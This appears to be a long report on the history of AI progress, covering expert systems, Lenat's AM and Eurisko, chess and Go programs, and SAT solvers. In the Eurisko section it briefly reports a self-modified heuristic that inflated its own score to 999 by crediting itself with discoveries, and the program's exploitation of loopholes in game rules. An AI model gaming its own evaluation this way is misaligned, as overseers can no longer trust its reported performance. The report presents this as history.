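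Combinatorial explosion by itself implies slow progress, which is no reason to stop work. Lighthill had no measurements of how fast any field was moving and, like Dreyfus and the ALPAC committee, compared results with promises or needs. The Council nevertheless cut its support, and for most of the following decade only a few British universities kept substantial AI groups. In the United States, Congress had told the Defense Department in 1969 to pay only for research with a direct military purpose, and the department's research agency cut its support for AI in the mid-1970s. People later called this period the first AI winter.

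Papert had listed four kinds of barrier to research: no finite machine can do the task, nobody has the theory yet, nobody will pay, or too few talented people are available. His list helps to separate a failure of methods from a lack of money. Flat results after a funding cut could come from any of the last three barriers. The flat results in translation before 1966 and in GPS during the 1960s are better evidence about methods, because capable people with funding were working hard on both.

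### Expert systems

One line of work avoided the explosion by relying on the narrow knowledge that Lighthill had mentioned. Dendral, which Edward Feigenbaum, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and others began at Stanford in 1965, worked out the structure of molecules. A mass spectrometer breaks a compound into fragments and measures their masses, and the chemist has to infer how the atoms fit together. The number of possible structures grows rapidly with the number of carbon atoms. A simple amine has 1,238 possible structures with ten carbon atoms and 14,715,813 with twenty, even without counting differences in how the atoms are arranged in space.

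Dendral used chemists' rules to infer from the masses which groups of atoms must be present and which could not be. It then generated only the structures that satisfied those constraints, predicted the spectrum each would produce, and ranked the structures by how well their predicted spectra matched the measurements. The generator used ordinary search, and most of the program's power came from the chemists' rules, which reduced the number of candidates before the search began.

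A program with enough knowledge needs almost no search. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote XCON for the Digital Equipment Corporation, which used it from 1980 to check customers' computer orders, add missing parts and lay out the components in their cabinets. XCON's rules nearly always determined the next step, so it rarely had to try one arrangement and go back. It was similar in this way to the algebra program in the previous section, whose search tree had a branching factor of one. The company estimated that XCON saved it tens of millions of dollars a year.

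Expert systems count as a new class of method under the criterion, because their guidance came from a different source. GPS relied on a general strategy that was supposed to suit any problem, while Dendral got most of its guidance from specialists in one subject. But Samuel and the chess programmers had also written knowledge of a particular game into their evaluation functions, and Gelernter's program used diagrams for guidance, so someone could reasonably describe expert systems as an old idea carried much further. It is also unclear what stall they ended. They brought AI programs into commercial use on a scale that no earlier work had reached, but they did so by giving up the general problem solving on which GPS had stalled.

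Expert systems, in turn, were limited by the human work they required. People had to interview experts, write the rules, and keep them consistent as the subject changed. XCON began with several hundred rules and had more than 6,000 by the late 1980s. Its maintainers changed about half of them every year, or some twelve every working day, and a new rule could interfere unexpectedly with old ones. The programs were also useless outside their subject. Faster computers did little to solve these problems, because the scarce resource was people's time. This differed from the stall in tree search, because adding rules still improved a program, though maintainers spent more and more of their effort keeping the growing collection working.

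The second AI winter began at about the same time, and these limits were only part of the cause. Many companies had bought expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used. By 1987 ordinary workstations could run Lisp about as well for much less money, and the market for the special machines collapsed. Several AI companies failed along with it, but Digital continued to use XCON to configure its orders.

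## AM and Eurisko, programs that searched for new ideas

People had to write every rule in an expert system by hand. A program that found useful concepts and rules for itself would not have that problem. *AM* (Lenat, 1976), a doctoral thesis at Stanford, described an attempt to build one. The program, also called AM, started with simple facts about sets and looked for interesting ideas in mathematics. It got as far as prime numbers, and then its discoveries became worse. Lenat spent the next six years on a successor, Eurisko, meant to get past the point where AM had stalled. People still disagree about why AM stalled, even though the cause should be easier to find in one program than in a whole field.

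### How AM worked

AM stored each concept as a record with about 25 slots, such as definition, examples, generalisations and worth. Lenat gave it 115 concepts, including sets, lists, equality and union but not number or proof, and left most of their slots blank. AM only filled in slots and checked them, which sometimes led it to create a new concept with blank slots of its own.

With a couple of hundred concepts, AM had some 4,000 blanks to fill at any time. Each took ten or twenty seconds, so AM could fill only a small fraction of them in a run of an hour or two. It used about 250 heuristics to choose among them. One was to try a less restrictive version of a concept that has very few examples. Another was to look at extreme cases. A heuristic could add a task to a list called the agenda, along with a reason for doing it and a rating for that reason.

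To rank a task, AM squared the ratings of its reasons, added the squares and took the square root. Reasons rated 100, 100 and 200 combine to about 245 instead of 400, so several weak reasons count for less than their sum. AM then multiplied the result by a weighted average of the worths of the concept, the slot and the type of action. It carried out the top task and then chose again.

AM depended less on how it ranked tasks than on the heuristics that proposed them. When Lenat made it alternate between the top task on its agenda and a random one, its behaviour looked much less sensible, but it still worked at half its usual speed because the heuristics had proposed only plausible tasks. AM had no other source of tasks, so removing a heuristic made its search smaller, and with no heuristics it would have done nothing. In a chess program, removing a heuristic makes the search larger, because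 the program can still fall back on every legal move.

### From sets to prime numbers

Early in a run, AM looked for examples of equal sets and found very few. It therefore weakened the definition of equality, which produced the relation "same length". *Discovery Systems*, a 1987 MIT paper by Haase, explains how AM got from there to numbers. An operation called CANONIZE looked for a way to convert lists to a standard form, so that two lists of the same length would become equal. It found one by replacing every element of a list with the symbol T. The lists (a, b, c) and (x, y, z) both become (T, T, T). Lenat named these rows of Ts "numbers".

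AM defined multiplication in its 57th task, and by the 65th it was listing the divisors of various numbers. In task 66, it applied the heuristic about extreme cases and looked for numbers with very few divisors. It found no number without divisors, and only 1 had a single divisor. It found 24 numbers with exactly two divisors, such as 13, but no pattern in them. It also found eleven numbers with exactly three, such as 49, and all eleven were perfect squares.

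In the next task AM took the square roots of those eleven numbers and found that each had exactly two divisors. The converse also held in every case it tried. AM estimated the chance of a coincidence at less than one in a thousand and raised the score of "numbers with two divisors" from 100 to 600. The user then told AM to call these numbers primes.

By task 80, AM had conjectured that every number greater than 1 is the product of exactly one collection of primes, which is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic. At task 106, it conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture and which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742. AM could not prove either statement and only checked them on about twenty examples. By then it was also printing a warning that no task on the agenda scored above 200 out of 1,000.

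### The decline and Lenat's diagnosis

AM defined about 200 new concepts. Lenat judged some 130 of them acceptable, meaning that a mathematician might have considered them, and about two dozen of those significant. He called the other sixty or seventy "real losers". AM spent time on the set of even primes, for example, which contains only the number 2. One of its best ideas, about numbers with unusually many divisors, was new to Lenat, but Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied these numbers in 1915.

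Lenat made these judgments about his own program, but he was frank about its decline. He wrote that performance got worse and worse as AM moved away from its starting concepts. It never mastered remainders or exponents, so its number theory went no further. Runs usually ended in a collapse, partly for lack of memory, but Lenat did not think memory or computing time was the main limit.

Lenat blamed a shortage of heuristics. Most of AM's specific rules concerned the concepts it had started with. When it reached numbers, it had to rely on rules about objects in general, because it could create new concepts but hardly any new heuristics for them. Lenat called heuristics "compiled hindsight". People learn rules of thumb for number theory by doing a lot of it, but AM needed them before it had done any.

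Lenat wondered whether the history of mathematics had the same structure, with each set of heuristics making a certain stock of discoveries possible and the next big discovery requiring a new heuristic. His example was non-Euclidean geometry, where Bolyai and Lobachevsky decided that a system could contradict intuition and still be consistent and interesting. Mathematicians now take this for granted. Lenat's idea is almost the jumps-and-plateaus claim, with "heuristic" in place of "class of method", but he left it to others to check against the historical record.

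### Eurisko

The obvious remedy was to have the program explore heuristics too, and *EURISKO* (1983) describes Lenat's attempt. Each heuristic became a concept with slots and a score, so heuristics could modify other heuristics. In one case, Eurisko took a successful rule and replaced an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version's conditions were met more often, but the rule was never actually relevant in more cases. Eurisko deleted the new version and made a rule against that kind of change.

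Eurisko could revise its own rules, and this had odd results. One new heuristic quickly reached a score of 999, nearly the maximum, and Lenat could not at first see why. Whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat had to put part of the code where Eurisko could not change it.

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat gave it 146 concepts from the game and a fleet of about twenty large ships, much like those that most players brought. Eurisko simulated battles between variants of this fleet, turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules, and used the rules to make the next variants. After many rounds it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with dozens of small weapons. In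 a typical first exchange of fire, this fleet lost about 15 ships and destroyed 5, leaving it with 81 ships against 15. Eurisko won the 1981 national tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 Eurisko won again with a fleet of mostly fast ships that had no armour.

Lenat contributed a lot to these results. The runs took 1,300 hours, and each morning he removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He credited the win about 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to Eurisko, adding that neither could have won alone. Many of the program's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, which left enough crew (100) after the first hit.

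Eurisko also helped to design three-dimensional computer chips, but it did less well in mathematics. Lenat had built it to get past AM's stall in that subject, but it failed to do so. After about 500 hours it had considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them as interesting. It had also produced eleven valuable heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory.

Lenat planned to enter the 1983 tournament too. According to later accounts, the organisers threatened to end the event if he won again, and he stayed away. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project in which people typed in common-sense knowledge.

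### The fit between Lisp and mathematics

By 1983 Lenat thought that the shortage of heuristics was only part of the problem. He gave another explanation in the Eurisko paper, and he and Brown took up the same question in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. AM defined each concept by a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. The test for a set of sets, for instance, checks that x is a set and that every element of x is a set. If AM replaced "set" with "list" in both places, it got the test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lisp grew out of the mathematical theory of functions, so a small change to a short piece of Lisp often produces another mathematical idea. AM was searching among short Lisp programs, so its early success looked more like a fluke to Lenat.

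This also explains the decline. As AM built concepts on top of concepts, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changing them seldom produced anything useful. Longer definitions bring back the combinatorial explosion of possible expressions, and nothing suggests that the useful ones multiply as fast as the useless ones.

The heuristics were even worse. Some contained more than a page of Lisp, and altering them almost always produced rubbish. Over the years Lenat divided them among more and more slots, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. Eurisko then began to find good heuristics. This is the closest thing to an experiment in the history of the two programs, and it favours the explanation from Lisp. However, Lenat made many other changes over those years that could also explain the improvement.

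### The critics, and Haase's reconstruction

In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna questioned whether the published descriptions explained AM at all. They complained that AI research relied too much on large, impressive programs with unclear theoretical content, and that AM's techniques were obscure despite its performance. Lenat and Brown replied in the same journal, crediting much of AM's success to the way it represented concepts. Their reply rather supports Ritchie and Hanna's complaint, because readers of the thesis would have credited the heuristics.

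Lenat's thesis contains evidence for the critics. He admitted that many of the heuristics were tangled together in large chunks of code, so he could not easily trace what each one contributed. He had also tidied the wording of the printed output. He ran some experiments, but he thought that removing heuristics to see what happened would rarely be worth an hour or two of computing each time. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University called AM "a methodological failure" because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures.

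Other researchers could not get the code for many years, and nobody independently reproduced the full results. Some of Lenat's files survive in an online archive, including a draft article on AM that he wrote for an AI handbook in 1978 and 1979. But researchers needed a working copy of the program so that they could remove one heuristic at a time.

Dietterich was a little unfair to Haase, who rebuilt parts of AM and Eurisko to find out where they went wrong. Haase started from the fact that a single round of combining concepts cannot go very far. With 115 concepts, an operation that combines two at a time gives at most 115 × 115, or 13,225, new definitions. To go further, a program has to combine its own results, which must be in a form its methods can work on.

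CANONIZE broke this requirement. It could detect only a few simple ways in which lists differ, such as the order or number of their elements, so it could do nothing further with a row of identical Ts. AM used the operation only once, to get from lists to numbers. Only the human observer understood that three Ts stood for every collection of three things. In Cyrano, Haase's own program, the number three was the class of all lists with three elements, so the same operation could in principle group numbers into further classes, as clock arithmetic does. As of 1987, Cyrano had not yet done this, though Haase expected it to.

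Haase's explanation is the most precise of the three because it identifies which step failed and why. But it covers less of the decline, since by his own account other heuristics in AM did reuse their results. One restricted addition to the newly found primes, which led to Goldbach's conjecture.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of self-improving AI, argued in 2008 that Eurisko stalled because its improvements to itself did not lead to enough further improvements. Suppose each new heuristic leads, on average, to half of another. Ten heuristics then lead to five more, then two or three, and eventually about ten extra in total. With an average of 0.9, the ten lead to 90 more. The process continues indefinitely only if the average stays at one or above, a condition that also matters for present-day AI systems that do AI research. The argument shows how a program can level off even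 though every improvement is real, but it does not explain why Eurisko's average was low, which the explanations from Lisp and from CANONIZE try to do.

### Whether anything ended the stall

Lenat's geometry experiment bears on the claim that only a new class of method ends a stall. He gave AM some twenty new concepts, such as point, line and angle, but no new heuristics. The work took about two days. AM then defined congruent and similar triangles, among other familiar ideas, and was almost as productive as it had been with sets. New material was enough to restart progress if we count the good concepts AM found in any subject, though the stall in number theory continued.

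Eurisko belongs to a new class by the criterion used for the earlier programs, since it generated heuristics as well as concepts. But it did not restart progress in number theory. This does not refute the claim that a new class is necessary to end a stall, because a necessary change may not be sufficient. It does not support the claim either, since the stall never ended and we cannot tell from this case what was needed to end it.

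## Chess and Go

Unlike AM and Eurisko, chess and Go programs have scores that measure how good they are from year to year. The two games are also similar. In both, two players who can see the whole board take turns, and luck plays no part. Programmers have worked on both since the 1960s or earlier, using the same generations of computers. Yet chess programs improved fairly evenly for half a century, while Go programs improved in something closer to steps.

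### Chess ratings since 1967

The table gives approximate Elo ratings for some of the strongest programs of their time.

| Year | Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Greenblatt's program | about 1,500 |
| 1980 | Best programs | about 2,000 |
| 1989 | Deep Thought | about 2,550 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | about 2,850 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.1, on a PC | about 2,890 |
| 2013 | Komodo, on a PC | about 3,150 |
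| 2021 | Stockfish 13, on a PC | about 3,540 |

The early ratings come from games against people and the later ones from lists based on games between programs. The lists disagree by up to 200 points, so only the long-term trend is informative. Over 54 years the ratings rose by about 2,000 points, or 38 a year. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found almost the same rate, 37.6 points a year, for programs from 1957 to 2019. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimated about 50 points a year over four decades. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014.

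*Historic trends in chess AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, looks for sudden leaps in the ratings of the year-end leaders on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list from 1984 to 2018. It assumes that the ratings follow a straight line and expresses any larger jump as the number of years the line would have taken to rise as far. It found no jump of ten years or more. The most notable was a jump of about 200 points in 2008, equal to four years of progress.

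Even that step had two causes. The Swedish association moved to faster computers in 2008, just as a much stronger program, Rybka 3, took the lead. Grace points out that the average program on the list gained 120 points from the move. But there was also a large jump on other lists whose hardware had not changed, so Rybka 3 must have contributed too.

### The value of looking one move further

The formula in the first section gives the depth a program can reach, but not how much better the program plays when it searches deeper. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories measured this with Belle, the world computer chess champion of 1980. He played copies of Belle against each other that were identical except that one looked a move further ahead. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) lists the results. In the first experiment, published in 1982, each extra move added an average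 of 246 rating points between depths of three and eight moves. A second experiment a year later gave 217 points between four and nine moves, and similar tests of four other programs gave between 195 and 232.

These results explain why chess ratings rose so evenly. Each doubling of speed adds the same depth, and extra depth adds strength at a roughly steady rate, so ratings rise in a straight line when hardware speed doubles at regular intervals. The numbers fit this explanation fairly well. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times the computing power is associated with 242 more rating points. Searching one move deeper took about six times the speed in the programs of the 1970s and 1980s, and by their estimate a sixfold increase corresponds to 188 points.

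Heinz thought most of the old experiments had too few games per match. For instance, Belle searching four moves ahead scored 16 points out of 20 against Belle searching three. By Heinz's method, the true scoring rate could be anywhere from about 62 to 98 per cent, which means a rating difference of 90 to over 600 points. He wanted at least a thousand games per match.

He therefore ran 14,650 games between copies of Fritz 6, a leading commercial program. Searching seven moves ahead instead of six raised the rating by 169 points, but searching twelve instead of eleven raised it by only 84. The deeper-searching copy lost roughly one game in nine at every depth, while its wins fell from 56 to 36 per cent and its draws rose from 31 to 52. Chess may impose a ceiling on Elo ratings, even though the scale itself has none. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, two nearly perfect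 programs will draw almost every game, and their ratings will be almost equal even if one searches much deeper.

Games between versions of one program also exaggerate the differences. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a 2021 experiment, reports that Stockfish 13 was 631 points ahead of Stockfish 3 in the developers' own tests but only 379 ahead on a list with many other programs. The measured gain per move in Belle and Fritz is therefore probably overstated.

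### From full-width search to Deep Blue

Bernstein's and Greenblatt's programs had considered only moves that looked plausible. In 1973 David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University abandoned this approach in Chess 4.0, which examined every legal move to a fixed depth and used alpha-beta pruning to skip lines that could not affect the result. Such a full-width search does not exclude a strong move just because it looks odd.

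Two techniques made it practical. In iterative deepening, the program searches one move ahead, then starts again and searches two, then three, until its time runs out. With an effective branching factor of 5.5, all the shallower searches together take only about 22 per cent as long as the last one. The program can begin each search with the best moves from the previous one, which gives alpha-beta the good ordering it needs. The other technique, which Greenblatt's program already used, is a hash table that stores the results for positions already searched. Different orders of the same moves often lead to the same position, so the program can look up the result instead of working it out again.

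In 1968 David Levy, an international master, bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. He later said that until 1977 no program had been worth a formal match. He won the bet in 1978 against Chess 4.7, but he lost one game. *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides, calls that game the first that any computer won against a master. By 1981 a program on a Cray supercomputer had a master's rating, and Belle soon earned one too.

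Belle had special circuits to generate and evaluate moves, and IBM took this approach to its limit with Deep Blue. Deep Blue had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips designed for chess, and it examined 200 million positions a second. During planning, its builders expected each tenfold increase in speed to add 200 rating points. Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996. After an upgrade, it won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½.

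The Swedish list covers programs on ordinary computers, so it never included Deep Blue, whose special hardware put it well ahead of the programs listed. In 2006, nine years after Deep Blue's win, Deep Fritz became the first program on a PC to beat a reigning world champion in a match. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the time from beginner to superhuman level at about 49 years, which also gives 2006 when counted from Bernstein's program. If the list had included both kinds of machine, 1997 might have looked like a jump of nearly ten years' progress, due largely to spending on special hardware.

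### Pruning without proof

Programmers also found ways to make riskier kinds of pruning work, although Marsland had advised against most of them in 1986.

Null-move pruning, which spread around 1990, lets the opponent move twice in a row. If a shallow search finds that the program is still winning comfortably after this free move, the position is almost certainly too good for the opponent to allow, and the program stops examining it. The reasoning fails in the rare positions where a player would prefer not to move. Late-move reductions became common in the 2000s. The program searches the first few moves in its ordering to full depth and the rest less deeply, then searches again any that score unexpectedly well. Both methods use a small search to decide where a large one is worthwhile, whereas the old selective programs rejected moves by their appearance.

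The Chess Programming Wiki's *Depth* reports one programmer's estimate that his program's effective branching factor had fallen to roughly 2. A program with that branching factor can look about 20 moves ahead by searching a million positions, compared with 8 for ideal alpha-beta. This comparison overstates the newer program's advantage, because that program examines many of those lines only thinly.

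*Measuring hardware overhang*, an experiment from 2020, estimated the combined effect of the software improvements. It limited how many positions Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, could examine, to match the speeds of older computers. Stockfish reached Kasparov's level on the equivalent of a 1994 home computer. Software had reduced the computing power needed to play at that level by a factor of between 100 and 1,000. Ideal alpha-beta reduces the work of a four-move search by a similar factor, about 450, but the later reduction came in many small steps over about twenty years. By the criterion in the first section, all these programs used the same class of method, because they searched sequences of legal moves and scored the results with a hand-written formula.

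One period does look like a stall. Grace saw almost no progress on the rating lists from 2008 to 2013, though one list's maintainers had been adjusting their rating method, which may have hidden some progress. Between 2013 and 2021, Stockfish gained 379 points, or 47 a year. Its developers had begun testing every small change with thousands of games played on volunteers' computers. Most of the gain came before they switched to a different class of method in 2020, so if the stall was real, better testing probably ended it.

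### How much of the gain came from hardware

Thompson and colleagues found that differences in computing power explain 88 per cent of the variation in chess ratings. That figure almost certainly overstates hardware's contribution. Software improved year after year as computers did, so a statistical comparison of ratings with computing power attributes much of the software's contribution to the hardware.

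Tests with actual programs can separate the contributions of hardware and software. The 2021 experiment found that Stockfish 3, released in 2013, needs 32 times as much computing power as Stockfish 13 to play equally well. Over the same eight years, a good home computer became about eight times as fast for chess. Software therefore contributed the equivalent of five doublings of speed, and hardware contributed about three. The experiment's estimate, based on ratings, attributes 30 to 50 per cent of the progress to hardware, but all its games lasted half a minute or less. For earlier decades, Grace had estimated hardware's share at about half, using very noisy data.

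The measured improvement in chess software depends partly on which computer is used for the test. Programmers tune their software to the machines of their day, as *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* explains. In its invented example, the new program beats the old one with a hundredth of the old computer's power, but the old program would need 10,000 times the new computer's power to catch up. The software improvement is therefore a hundredfold on the old machine and ten-thousandfold on the new one.

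### Why tree search failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board with 361 points. A player captures stones by surrounding them and wins by controlling more of the board at the end. An average position allows about 250 moves. By the formula in the first section, a program that examines a million positions searches 2.5 moves ahead without pruning and 5 with ideal alpha-beta, compared with 4.1 and 8.1 in chess.

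But the number of possible moves cannot be the whole explanation, because five moves of look-ahead were enough for a respectable game of chess. Programs also played Go badly on the 81-point board that beginners often use, where the tree is not much wider than in chess.

The greater difficulty was judging the positions at the end of the search. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning, and a program can do it in an instant. In Go, all stones are worth the same. The value of a position depends on which groups of stones will survive and how much territory they will control, and a player may need to read dozens of moves ahead to find out. Even capturing a large group can be a mistake if the moves could have gained more elsewhere.

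Programmers therefore tried to write down what good players know. Modern Descartes' *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025), an essay by a programmer who built his own version of AlphaGo Zero, describes GnuGo, which had separate modules for openings, invasions, races to capture and other parts of the game, each full of hand-tuned numbers. Its rules classified every group as either safe or unsafe, so it wasted moves protecting groups that were almost certain to live. It also gave too much weight to local fights when a move elsewhere mattered more. It played better than only about a quarter of casual human players.

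Go ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan for the strongest amateurs. Professionals have their own scale. Each rank of difference corresponds to roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player places before the game starts. In the Ing Challenges, which ran until 2000, the year's best program received a large handicap against strong teenagers. Grace found that the handicap the programs needed fell by slightly less than one stone a year, but unevenly. It dropped from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and at another point stayed the same for three years. The organisers lowered it in steps of two, which makes the record look more uneven than the programs' progress was.

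### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 Rémi Coulom found a way around the lack of an evaluation function for Go. A game of Go is hard to judge halfway through but easy to score at the end, so his program, Crazy Stone, finished the game many times with random moves and counted how often each side won. In the same year, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a rule for deciding which moves to try most often. The two methods together became the standard form of Monte Carlo tree search.

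The program keeps a tree of the positions it has examined and repeats four steps thousands of times per move. First, it starts at the current position and follows the most promising move at each point down the tree. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position. From there it runs a playout, playing random moves for both sides until the game ends. Finally, it goes back up the tree and records the win or loss at every position it passed through.

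To choose a move on the way down, the program calculates a score for each one:

score = w/n + c √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of playouts that began with the move, w is how many of them the program won, and N is the total for all moves. The first part is the win rate. The second is a bonus for moves that the program has seldom tried, and the constant c sets its size. With c = 1 and 100 playouts so far, three moves might look like this:

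| Move | Playouts | Wins | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The program tries C next, although C has the worst win rate, because ten playouts give little information about it. If C again wins four of ten, its score falls to 0.88, just below B's new score of 0.90, and the program switches to B. Over thousands of playouts, the program tries the best moves more and more often, and it finally plays the one it has tried most.

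This method is a new class by the report's criterion, because its guidance comes from the outcomes of simulated games, whereas GnuGo's came from hand-written rules. It also gave programmers a use for faster computers. Grace cites tests in which each doubling of computing power added around 100 Elo points, though the gain shrank with further doublings.

In 2005 the strongest Go programs held middling kyu ranks. Zen, a program that used the new method, gained close to one rank a year on KGS, a popular Go server, between 2009 and 2013. By 2011 it had reached 5 dan, which is stronger than the vast majority of amateurs. In 2008 the program MoGo beat a professional in a game where it received nine handicap stones, and by 2012 Zen could do so with four.

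It is hard to say whether Monte Carlo tree search caused a jump in Go. Grace estimates that Go programs improved by about one rank a year on average for three decades, which would make the progress with tree search a continuation of an old trend. But the early ratings are largely guesses, because programs rarely played in rated tournaments. Progress was probably faster from 2006 to 2011 than before, but this is closer to a temporary change in rate than to a single jump.

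The programs' best rank on KGS hardly rose between 2011 and 2015. Random playouts were still poor at local fights where only one precise sequence of moves works.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks. One network learned from human games to predict which moves a strong player would consider, so the search could concentrate on a few moves out of 250. Another used games that AlphaGo had played against itself to learn to estimate who would win from a given position. This gave AlphaGo the evaluation function that earlier Go programs had lacked. AlphaGo combined this network's estimate with the results of quick playouts.

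In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four to one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, deep learning was already improving other Go programs before AlphaGo. Modern Descartes estimates that early neural networks could beat about 75 per cent of human players without searching.

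AlphaGo Zero, which followed in October 2017, used one network both to suggest moves and to predict the winner, and it learned without human games. At first the network's judgments were random. The program used them to guide a search, which usually found somewhat better moves than the network would have chosen alone. It then trained the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner, and repeated the process with the improved network. According to a World Economic Forum article (2017), using a single network simplified training enough to make starting from random play feasible. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none.

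### Whether AlphaGo was a jump

DeepMind rated its programs on a scale where about 230 points correspond to one amateur rank. The last column of this table uses that figure to show how many amateur ranks separate each program from the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, then one of the best commercial programs.

| Program | Main computing hardware | Rating | Ranks above Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, 2015 | Ordinary processors | 1,929 | 0 |
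| AlphaGo, smallest version tested | 1 graphics processor | 2,181 | 1.1 |
| AlphaGo on one machine | 8 graphics processors | 2,890 | 4.2 |
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui, 2015 | 176 graphics processors | 3,140 | 5.3 |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016 | 48 of Google's own AI chips | 3,739 | 7.9 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 4 of Google's own AI chips | 5,185 | 14.2 |

At one rank a year, the match against Fan Hui represents about five years of progress and the match against Lee Sedol about eight, both short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires. AlphaGo Zero exceeds ten years, but it came two years and many improvements after the Fan Hui match, and games between versions of one program probably inflate its rating, as they did Stockfish's. But if the pace after 2011 had fallen to a third of a rank a year, even the eight ranks to the Lee Sedol version would have taken 24 years. On the older trend,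 AlphaGo was if anything slightly late, since the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated progress in 2011 and predicted superhuman play within four years.

Hardware explains part of the step. With one graphics processor, AlphaGo was only about one rank better than Crazy Stone. Thompson and colleagues estimate that in the Lee Sedol match AlphaGo used some 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue had. They multiply a roughly 75-fold increase in the number of processors by a hundredfold improvement in each. The estimate is very rough, partly because sources disagree about which hardware AlphaGo used. Modern Descartes gives around 700 graphics processors, while DeepMind's later account gives the 48 chips in the table.

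AlphaGo also had an unusually large staff and budget. Most earlier Go programs came from one or two people or a university group, while DeepMind's first paper on AlphaGo had twenty authors. DeepMind had access to Google's money and computers, though its spending on the project isn't public. Some of the eight-rank gap between AlphaGo and Crazy Stone is therefore due to the difference in resources between a large company and a very small team.

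But resources without the networks would probably not have been enough. MoGo ran on 800 processor cores of a Dutch supercomputer when it won with a nine-stone handicap in 2008. AlphaGo Zero needed far less hardware during play than the version that beat Lee Sedol, but a great deal for training. In 2019 David Wu trained KataGo, an improved program of the same kind, to superhuman strength in 19 days on fewer than thirty graphics processors. Once people knew the method, a tiny team could repeat the achievement. The step from 2015 to 2017 therefore counts as a jump in the best result. The main cause was a new method, but money made the jump earlier and steeper than it would otherwise have been.

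Over a longer period, the rise looks less abrupt. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) found that programs took more than thirty years to go from beginner to superhuman level. Chess took longer, at 49 years, but the difference is not enormous.

### The same method in both games

In December 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess. It beat Stockfish 8 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Critics objected that Stockfish had been given a fixed minute for every move. In a later match of 1,000 games under fairer conditions, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. The first result corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points and the second to about 50, so even the first lead equaled only two or three years of ordinary progress. AlphaZero examined roughly a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish.

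In 2020 Stockfish's developers kept its search but replaced its hand-written evaluation with a small neural network that runs quickly on ordinary processors. This gained roughly another 100 rating points. By the report's criterion, Stockfish now belonged to a new class of method, but the change neither ended a stall nor caused a jump in strength.

Chess programmers always had a usable evaluation function. They could start from a count of the pieces and improve it gradually, while faster computers and better pruning deepened the search. Go programmers had nothing comparable until random playouts gave them a crude evaluation in 2006 and neural networks gave them a good one in 2015. Go programs improved fastest after those two changes. Once they could evaluate positions, they also benefited from better hardware about as much as chess programs did. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold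 increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 points in Go and 242 in chess, although the Go estimate may include some of the improvement that came from neural networks.

Part of the contrast may also be due to how strong chess programs already were. By 2017 they were hundreds of rating points above the best humans and drew many of their games, so even a much better evaluation could raise their ratings only a little. Neural networks might have produced a jump in chess too if they had arrived in 1980, but chess programs had reached superhuman strength without them, while Go programs had not. Play on the small Go board also supports evaluation as the main explanation, because programs played badly there before 2006 even though the game tree was not much wider than in chess.

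## Logic and optimization solvers, where software can be measured apart from hardware

The ratings of chess and Go programs reflect both better software and faster computers. The two are easier to separate for solvers, which are programs that take any problem of a certain type and search for an exact answer. A researcher can run an old solver and a new one on the same problems and the same computer, then compare the times.

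### Satisfiability and clause learning

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, asks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Suppose a host is choosing among three guests. Ann or Bob must come. If either of them comes, Carl must come too. But Bob and Carl refuse to come together. Of the eight possible guest lists, only the list of Ann and Carl meets every condition. Engineers use SAT solvers to check computer chip designs, which can involve thousands of variables or more.

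A backtracking solver guesses one value at a time and follows the consequences. If it guesses that Bob comes, one condition requires Carl to come and another forbids it, so the solver undoes the guess and leaves Bob off the list. The standard version dates from 1962 and was still dominant in the early 1990s.

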